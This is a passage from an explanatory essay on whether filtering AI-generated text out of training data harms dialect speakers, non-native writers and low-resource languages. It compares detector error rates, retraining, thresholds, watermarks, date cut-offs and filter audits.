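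Other text may not easily replace what a filter deletes. Yang calculated how nine models would adjust their parameters when trained on different texts. The adjustments for the same problem in African American English and in standard English were less alike than those for two unrelated texts in standard English. So a standard English version of a deleted dialect page, with the same information, would probably not teach a model the same things. Yang also found that recent models, including GPT-5.5, still reason less well when a problem is in African American English, a gap that a filter could widen. But Yang did not vary the training data, and traces the gap to several stages of model development, only one of which is the choice of text.

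### The cost of leaving synthetic text in

Leaving training data unfiltered also affects minority writing, because the synthetic text dilutes it and adds to the risk of model collapse. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that communities with little text face a further risk, because they may have to supplement their own writing with synthetic text, which would contaminate their data.

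One way to compare the two options is to count how many synthetic documents a filter removes for each of the group's documents it deletes. With the milder error rates, it removes 44 if a third of the corpus is synthetic, 10 if a tenth is, and fewer than 5 if 5% is. The same filter can therefore have a ratio nine times higher on one corpus than on another. Nobody has measured how many synthetic documents do as much harm as losing one document in a dialect, so these ratios can't show which option is better.

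Some evidence suggests that large models tolerate bad data well. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, adding random strings or documents with scrambled word order to the training data hurt small models. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters mostly caught up with those trained on the clean pool, and many of the scrambled mixtures even helped. If synthetic text were equally harmless, there would be little reason to remove it with a filter that also deletes human writing. But the paper suggests that a large model can learn to distinguish random strings from real text, and warns that false content that looks like good writing could still do damage. Fluent synthetic text is closer to such content than to scrambled words.

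The two kinds of loss also differ for rare words, which can carry a great deal of social meaning in a dialect, as Zaghouani points out. Suppose a regional word occurs in three documents and the filter's errors are independent. The chance that the filter deletes all three is 0.1% if its false positive rate is 10%, and 23% if the rate is 61%. Errors that cluster on one writer or website would raise both figures. Keeping synthetic text only makes such words a smaller share of the data, as long as later models still train on the original documents.

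If a third of the pages in a crawl are synthetic, filtering with a current detector that has a low error rate on the group's kind of writing would therefore probably be better for the group. If the corpus contains little synthetic text, or the detector makes errors like those of 2023 detectors, leaving the synthetic text in would probably harm the group less.

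## Can the bias be repaired or avoided?

A filter's effect on a group depends mostly on how often the detector flags text that members of the group wrote themselves. A developer can try to lower that rate by retraining the detector or changing its threshold, or can look for other evidence of where a text came from.

### Retraining on the detector's mistakes

Pangram describes how it trains its detector in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). The company starts with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier and sets aside 4 million of them for testing. For each human document used in training, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror", a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. For a four-star review of a café, the prompt asks for a four-star review of that café with the same number of words. Because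 the topic, length and rating match, the classifier can separate the two only by how they are written.

Adding more random examples soon stopped helping. Accuracy leveled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, and was still no higher than 98% at 100,000. Emi and Spero think this is because most examples are too easy to teach the classifier anything. They look for harder ones with a loop called hard negative mining:

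1. Train the classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts, where every flag is an error.
3. Pick up to 10,000 wrongly flagged texts from each kind of writing, and generate a mirror for each.
4. Add the texts and their mirrors to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The mirrors in the third step matter for fairness as well as accuracy. If the team added only the wrongly flagged learner essays, the classifier could learn to label all learner English as human, and would then miss chatbot text that imitates a learner's writing.

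These are the false positive rates on the texts set aside for testing:

| Human writing | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Learners of English | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Email (none in training) | 6.60% | 0.00% |

The email figure is doubtful, because elsewhere the same report gives 0.8% for a version trained without email. The pool had 165,000 texts by learners, which were a separate category in the mining. Dialect had no category, so it entered the training set only where it happened to appear in reviews or other sources. A developer who copied the method could add a dialect category if there were enough old dialect writing to fill it.

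*How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) describes further steps to protect non-native writers. Pangram trains on English text from foreign web domains, on informal posts and on many other languages, and some of its prompts ask a model to write like a non-native speaker. The detector flagged 8 of 25,021 texts (0.032%) in four collections of learner English that the company had kept out of training. At the detector's general error rate of 0.01%, only two or three errors would be expected, and chance would produce eight or more less than 1% of the time. Learners therefore probably fare slightly worse, although Emi calls their rate not significantly higher. A difference of two texts in 10,000 would hardly affect a corpus.

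Dutta and colleagues tried a similar loop on RAIDAR, the detector that measures how much a language model changes a text when rewriting it. They trained it on equal numbers of pre-2019 posts and rewrites of them by language models, then ran it on other pre-2019 posts. They added the half of the false positives with the highest scores to the human examples, retrained, and repeated this until the false positive rate reached 1%. On YouTube comments from 2019, the retrained detector still made many errors:

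| News channel | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 13.85% ± 2.34 | 11.00% ± 2.20 |
| MSNBC | 16.90% ± 4.71 | 15.33% ± 2.17 |
| Fox News | 14.80% ± 1.46 | 9.26% ± 2.69 |

Only the improvement for Fox News is clearly larger than the margins of error. The team reports no post-retraining results for r/BlackPeopleTwitter or for comments about LGBTQ+ people, so there is no evidence that retraining helped the groups they were most concerned about.

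Scale probably explains much of the gap between the two results. Pangram had millions of human texts to search, and its network takes the text itself as input. RAIDAR's classifier receives only a few measurements of how much a rewrite differs from the original, so extra examples can't help it make distinctions that those measurements don't capture. Dutta and colleagues also don't mention making synthetic counterparts for the posts they added.

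### Separate thresholds

A developer who can't retrain a detector can still set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a threshold of .90 flags 1% of standard prose and 10% of learners' posts, while .97 flags 1% of learners' posts. Using .97 for learners would equalize the false positive rates, but the detector would miss more synthetic text wherever the developer used the higher threshold.

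Resetting a detector's threshold can reduce false positives for a group of writers, but how much synthetic text it still catches depends on how well it distinguishes the group's writing from synthetic text. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on 3,811 human passages in Kazakh from before ChatGPT. At its default threshold, one English-trained detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages in the test. When Ozaman reset the thresholds of five such detectors to allow 1% false positives, none of them caught more than 1.3% of the synthetic text, which made them useless as filters.

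A classifier that Ozaman trained on Kazakh did much better. It ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of .998, but its default threshold was too low. It flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. A stricter threshold reduced the rate for the short passages to 1.0%, but the classifier then caught only 47.1% and 62.7% of the text from two Kazakh-built models it had not been trained on.

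The main obstacle on the web is that pages rarely include information about who wrote them. A program can determine a page's length, language and address, but not the writer's first language or dialect. Visokay and colleagues used one threshold for English and one for all other languages together, because over half of their non-English pages were in languages for which they had no test texts. A filter could use a country's web domain as a proxy for a writer's background, but a lenient threshold for Vietnamese domains would not help a Vietnamese engineer who posts on an American forum. Dialect classifiers are no substitute either, because the one that Deas and colleagues checked was often wrong.

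Another option, which needs no information about the writer, is to delete a page only if two different kinds of detector flag it. Across 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, or 0.3%, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On fully synthetic English text, each detector alone caught about 72%. Their misses overlapped somewhat, which implies that both would flag about 58%. The false positive rate could still be high for particular groups, as shown by the TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged in 2023.

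### Smirnov's impossibility argument

Smirnov argues that a detector which relies only on typicality (how predictable a text is to a language model) can't be made fair by adjusting its scores. The argument assumes that a human-written text's score depends on nothing else, rises with typicality, and does so in the same way for every group of writers. Suppose that typicality runs from 0 to 10, and that different thresholds give these illustrative results:

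| Texts flagged | Synthetic | Formal human | Informal human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality above 6 | 90% | 40% | 5% |
| Typicality above 7 | 75% | 25% | 2% |
| Typicality above 8 | 60% | 15% | 1% |

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the texts, so it can only move the filter from one row to another. A developer who must catch 90% of synthetic text has to accept the first row's error rates of 40% and 5%. The other rows have different error rates, but none has equal rates for both groups, and the only rule of this kind that would is flagging texts at random.

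A second result sets a minimum on the formal writers' false positive rate:

false positive rate ≥ detection rate − *δ*

Here *δ* is the largest gap that any rule based on typicality can achieve between the share of synthetic texts and the share of formal human texts it flags. If *δ* is .5, a detector that catches 90% of synthetic text must flag at least 40% of formal human writing. A separate threshold for formal prose would not avoid this trade-off. In the table, lowering the share of formal human writing flagged from 40% to 15% reduces the detection rate for formal synthetic text from 90% to 60%.

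The proof doesn't rule out a detector that uses information other than typicality. Smirnov argues from experiments that such information is plentiful for familiar models but doesn't carry over to new ones. The experiments covered six families of repair on three small models, along with combinations of detectors. The table gives examples of the results. False positive rates are for formal student essays unless otherwise noted.

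| Attempted repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract typicality from the detector's internal numbers after training | ELECTRA's rate fell only from 5.5% to 4.7% |
| Erase it with LEACE, a standard method | The rate rose by 10.7 percentage points |
| Penalize scores that track predictability during training | RoBERTa's rate rose from 40% to 98%, and its AUC on unfamiliar models fell from .89 to .04 |
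| Reward features that work for every language model | DeBERTa's rate fell from 69% to 63%, but its rate for *New York Times* articles rose from 34% to 77% |
| Combine eight detectors | The rate was 19.8%, against 7.6% for the best single detector |

Smirnov allows two exceptions. The first is to train on labeled human texts from the affected group. With the threshold set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, adding formal essays reduced their false positive rate from 68% to 42%. Adding both formal and non-native essays gave rates of 50% for formal essays and 17% for non-native ones. Adding only non-native essays raised the formal rate to 72%. One aggressive penalty cut the formal rate to 14% but raised the non-native rate to 80%. A developer therefore has to include every group the filter will affect and check all of them after each change.

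The second exception is text from familiar sources. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, ELECTRA had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections, but only 13% when the human and synthetic texts came from the same domain. Detectors can also become familiar with a new model from a few examples. A simple classifier built on a language model that had never been trained for detection matched the fully trained detector on new models with only about 10 to 15 labeled examples of each class.

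The weakest part of the argument is its premise that a single number for each text can account for a detector's performance. On familiar models, one number reproduced at least 99% of the detectors' performance, but on unfamiliar models, which the argument is mainly about, detection drew on three to ten numbers. The premise also failed for the largest detector Smirnov tested, which has 8 billion parameters. A new threshold reduced that detector's false positive rate for *New York Times* articles from 61% to 16% while the detector still caught 90% of synthetic text. The argument therefore applies better to small classifiers than to large ones.

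The low error rates of commercial detectors suggest that the bias can shrink, but they don't disprove the theorem, because those detectors may well use more than typicality. Pangram's method resembles Smirnov's two exceptions on a very large scale: it uses many kinds of human examples and synthetic ones from many models. General-purpose models also seem to become better detectors as they improve. Among the models that Desai and colleagues asked to judge texts, accuracy correlated closely with general ability (*r* = .94).

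Commercial detectors avoid false positives partly by accepting more misses, and Pangram adjusts its detector's scores to make this trade. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram's detector flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, and the miss rate varied strongly with the version of the model used to rewrite them. These misses might not matter to a developer who wants to keep AI-edited text anyway.

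Price is a harder problem. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, but at the price reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), $0.05 per 100 words, checking a trillion words would cost $500 million. A developer could instead apply the published training method to a small classifier, but it is unclear how close its error rates would be to Pangram's.

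### Keeping text by date or website

A developer can do without a detector by training only on text from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. A dated archive copy is better evidence of a text's age than the date printed on the page, because the owner may have changed the text after that date. Ozaman took human passages from a May 2022 copy of Kazakh Wikipedia and from web pages that Common Crawl had captured before the release.

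A late-2022 cut-off does not favor one style of writing over another, but by December 2026 it excludes four years of new events, words and writers. Those writers include younger people and recent learners of English who started publishing online after 2022. The corpus would include dialects as people wrote them on the older web, without their newer slang.

Old text isn't always natural writing either. Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of 52 randomly chosen human passages to be valid. Twelve of the others were broken or cut short, and five read like machine translation, which is common on the web in languages with little original text online. A date cut-off is therefore a weaker guarantee of good human writing in those languages.

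A less drastic version keeps all text from before ChatGPT and filters only later text. If half of a group's documents are that old, a filter with a 10% false positive rate for the group would remove 5% of its documents instead of 10%. It would also keep the rare words in the older half.

Developers could also choose recent text by website. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers according to how many other sites linked to them and how important those sites were. They estimate that in August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the best-connected tier contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the least connected. But the two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of all pages, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. A developer who dropped those tiers would lose the pages of most small businesses, local groups and people with their own websites.

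### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record is information attached to a text about who or what produced it. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on AITDNA, a research collection of 353 English essays and scientific texts, 258 of them written by people working with a language model. Its provenance records include the share of tokens that the model contributed. A developer with this information could keep a text that a model had corrected and drop one that it had drafted, without guessing from the style.

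Ordinary web text almost never comes with a record like this. When someone pastes an essay into a web form, any record stays in the program where they wrote it. A filter that required records would exclude nearly all older writing, as well as anything written in software that didn't create them. If it also rejected every text with a record of AI use, it would penalize non-native writers who disclosed that they had used AI to correct their English.

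A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. Researchers at Google proposed one in 2011 because the company's machine translations were ending up on web pages it used to train its translation program. When the program had several almost equally good translations to choose from, it would pick one by a hidden rule. The rule converted each translation into ones and zeros and favored those with more ones than chance would produce. Google could later apply the same rule to web pages, recognize its own translations and leave them out of the training data.

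A more recent scheme, which Emi and Spero summarize, makes a model use certain "green" tokens more often than usual. Suppose a secret rule makes half of all tokens green at each step, and the model picks a green one 70% of the time. A person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones, give or take 7, while the model would use about 140. A person would reach 140 by chance less than once in 100 million texts. The choice of green tokens is essentially random, so a small vocabulary or a dialect doesn't make a person's writing look marked, an advantage that no style-based detector has.

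Watermarks only work for models whose developers use them. Emi and Spero considered them impractical in 2024 because several unmarked open models were already in circulation. A company can still watermark its own model's output and remove that text from later crawls, as Google intended. To find text from other companies' models, it would need the secret rules behind their watermarks.

Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which a small paraphrasing model greatly reduced the detection of watermarked text. It also cites later work finding that paraphrasing only dilutes the watermark, so a long enough text is still detectable.

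People who use a watermarked model to improve their English are the most likely to lose text to a watermark filter. If the model chose only a fifth of the tokens in a 200-token text, the text would contain about 108 green tokens, well within the normal range for unmarked text. The same proportion in a 2,000-token article would give about 1,080, or 3.6 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A filter with a threshold of four standard deviations would keep both texts but delete an article that the model had reworded throughout.

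### Selecting by quality and lowering weights

A developer could also filter text by quality alone, regardless of where it came from. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025), GPT-4o mini labeled each line of 20,000 web documents and described what was wrong with the low-quality lines. The team then trained a smaller classifier to label more text in the same way. Filtering line by line can remove a menu or an advertisement while keeping the article around it.

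Filtering text by quality, rather than by whether a machine wrote it, would keep useful synthetic text and discard spam by people and machines alike. But a language model used to judge quality may give low ratings to a dialect's grammar or a learner's mistakes. Most of the older filters that Deas and colleagues tested favored mainstream English over African American English.

Cleaning pages line by line could be more useful before running a detector. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pangram 3.3* that lists, instructions and templated text are more likely to cause false positives, and advise users to remove headers and footers first. Page templates probably caused many of Open Pangram's errors on old web pages, so removing the templates might prevent some of those errors without deleting anything a person wrote for the page.

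A developer who does use a detector can lower the weight of flagged texts instead of deleting them. In the earlier example of a million documents, a minority group wrote 6% of the corpus and language models wrote 40%. The table compares deleting every flagged document with giving it a quarter of the normal weight:

| Group's share of the training data | Error rates of 1% and 10% | Error rates from the TOEFL study |
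|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Flagged documents deleted | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Flagged documents at a quarter weight | 7.7% | 4.8% |

Giving suspect text a lower weight instead of removing it reduces both the benefit of a good detector and the harm of a bad one, so it suits a developer who doesn't know the group's false positive rate. It affects the same writers as a hard filter, but less severely as long as the weights stay well above zero. With the steep exponent that Drayson and colleagues used, a human text with a middling score would get almost no weight.

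### Auditing a filter on old text

Developers can find out how a filter treats different groups before they use it. Nearly every flag on a text from before ChatGPT is an error, so they need only run the filter on old writing by people whose background they know:

1. Collect old texts by learners of English, speakers of several dialects and writers of formal prose, plus a random sample of old web pages. Speakers of each dialect should confirm that the texts are in it.
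2. Match the kinds and lengths of text in the corpus. About a fifth of the pages in the latest crawl that Visokay and colleagues sampled have fewer than 150 words.
3. Run the complete filter, with the same text extraction, threshold and deletion rule as on the real corpus.
4. Run it with the same settings on new synthetic text, since a filter that flags nothing would otherwise look perfectly fair.
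5. Publish the share of texts removed for each group and source, with the number of texts and websites behind each figure.

It is important to test a filter with its exact deletion rule because the choice of which labels to delete can change the error rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both made very few errors when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted. A filter that deleted "mixed" texts could therefore remove far more human writing than the detector's headline error rate suggests.

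Visokay and colleagues did much of this audit by measuring Open Pangram's error rates on old web pages. They also checked that the flagged pages were not early machine-written text. They ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 old pages, including 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, and it flagged none of those 1,593. Their audit has no information about the writers.

Ozaman's results for Kazakh show why a breakdown by source is useful. All the texts are human-written, and each detector uses its default threshold.

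| Source | Fakespot | Desklib | Classifier trained on Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 27.2% | 48.3% | 6.1% |
| News | 21.3% | 56.8% | 7.9% |
| General web pages | 24.7% | 61.5% | 10.3% |
| School reports and essays | 33.3% | 79.6% | 4.2% |
| Passages cut to 50 words | 87.6% | 82.0% | 24.4% |

Fakespot flagged an average of 25.5% of full-length passages, but almost nine in ten short ones. The Kazakh classifier made the fewest errors on school writing, while Desklib did almost as badly there as on short passages.

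The audit needs a few hundred texts for each group, from as many websites as possible. With 391 human passages, Ozaman found that a threshold meant to flag 1% of human text could actually flag from 0.4% to 2.6%. Because errors cluster by website, 300 pages from three sites would be much less informative than one page from each of 300 sites. Some of the texts should come from unpublished collections, since a detector may have been trained on the public ones.

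Reports on open models such as *Olmo 3* already state how many documents their filters removed. If the audit's results were published with those totals, outsiders could estimate how filtering changed each group's share of the corpus. For example, if a filter kept 87% of learners' old posts and 72% of the whole crawl, learners' share would probably have risen by about a fifth.
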